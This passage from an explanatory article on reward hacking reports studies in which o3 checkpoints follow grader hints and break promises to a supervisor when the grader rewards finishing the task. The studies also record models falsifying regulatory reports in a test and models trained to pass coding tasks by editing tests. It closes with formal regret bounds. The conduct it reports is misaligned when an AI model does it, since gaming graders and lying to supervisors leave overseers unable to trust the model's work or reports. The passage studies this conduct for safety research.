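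They also tried to predict which of 13 reward models would train the best policy. Accuracy measures that ignored probably harmless mistakes usually predicted this better than ordinary accuracy did. But their correlation with the results of training stayed below 0.4, so developers can't yet use them to choose a reward model reliably.

### Whether training teaches models to follow the grader

If the replies based on reasoning are right, reinforcement learning can teach a model a general strategy of doing whatever the grader seems to reward, which can then lead it to exploits it has never tried. The best evidence for this comes from versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during capabilities training, before any safety training.

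*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a test in which the instructions asked for one kind of number, odd or even, and a hint implied that the other kind would earn the reward. The late version of the model followed the hint more often than the early one. It did so even when the hint was in an obscure, notoriously hard-to-read programming language, and it decoded the hint by reasoning alone. It still followed the hint in some runs when the prompt stated that doing so would be misaligned.

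Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, measured how often o3 reasoned about grading, reward or oversight that was not part of the scenario in the prompt. This became more common during training, in tests of both alignment and capabilities. In the alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model recognised in its reasoning that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Longer reasoning does not explain the trend, since in one test the model reasoned about oversight more and more often while the length of its reasoning hardly changed. Successful reward hacking in the training environments remained very rare over the same period, even as the model reasoned more about how it was graded.

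To find out whether beliefs about the grader change what a model does, Apollo Research and OpenAI ran an experiment on the same training run, which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They wrote thousands of fictional articles, memos and other documents. One set described an OpenAI grader that rewards a certain coding style and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, that prefers the opposite. A second set swapped the two preferences. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each set, gave both copies the same tasks and calculated:

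grader gap = share of outputs in the style when the grader prefers it − share when the grader prefers the opposite.

The gap is zero if the model ignores both authorities and positive if it sides with the grader. The second authority is necessary because a model that learned only about the grader might infer that users want the same style and adopt it for their sake. The preferences were also kept out of the prompt, because models often recognise such a prompt as a test.

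They tested four versions of o3, using three coding styles and 14 sets of tasks. On average, later versions sided with the grader more, whether it conflicted with the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. When the conflict in the documents was between two of these other authorities, the gap changed much less. The trend was strong on some tasks but weak or uncertain on others.

The researchers then studied honesty instead of coding style. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a tool it needs to complete its coding task.

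| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The last column measures how strongly the model's honesty depended on what it believed the grader wanted. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

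Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research had trained two models on coding tasks, which the models learned to pass by editing the tests. For one coding style, the average grader gap was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were 15 and 2. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so at least gpt-oss-120b seems to have learned something more general than that trick. But *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* explains that reward-seeking and reward hacking can also occur separately. A model may skip difficult tests out of habit, without reasoning about reward.

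The trend comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the extra training on documents may have changed more than the model's beliefs. The results also do not show that the model is a reward optimiser in Turner's sense. When the grader rewarded honesty, the late model usually left the task unfinished, as a reward optimiser would, but it could also have done so out of honesty. Højmark and colleagues did not try to distinguish a model that values the grader's approval from one that seeks it for some further purpose. They do show that reinforcement learning can make behaviour depend more on beliefs about the grader, which is enough for a model to find an exploit by inference.

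### What the objection changes in the formal results

Turner is right that we cannot infer from a specified reward alone that training will produce its best policy, or that the trained system will care about reward. The boat that initially almost never circles is a counterexample to the first inference. Results about argmax J(R̂) therefore show what sufficient search could find, but they don't predict the outcome of a particular training run. They can also be falsely reassuring, since training can stall at a mediocre output even when the reward is exactly right.

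Turner also concluded that researchers should stop looking for objectives that are safe to maximise and concentrate on how training shapes a system's thinking. The first half of this advice goes too far, because a flawed reward can reinforce bad behaviour long before training approaches the optimum, and a more accurate reward would reinforce less of it.

Several of the formal results never needed an optimal policy. The definition of a hackable pair, for all its strictness, compares any two policies, and Laidlaw and colleagues' limit on lost true return applies to any change of policy. The limit on regret needs only a small correction. Suppose R̂ is never off by more than ε for any action, and training stops at a policy whose specified return is δ below the maximum. The middle difference in the three-part formula for regret is then at most δ instead of at most 0, so

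regret ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ) + δ.

Developers seldom know δ, because they don't know the maximum. But they can compare the trained policy with the one they started from. If training has raised the specified return by g, the same reasoning shows that the true return has changed by at least

g − 2ε/(1 − γ).

This holds wherever training stops and whatever the system cares about, provided that ε really does limit the error for every action.

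The objection that training may not produce the optimal policy is strongest against results about extreme optimisation, such as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem that everything missing from the reward ends at its minimum. Whether training gets that far depends on the system as well as the reward. A policy that only repeats what has scored well may never try a rare exploit, but a model that can work out what its grader checks could find it on the first attempt.
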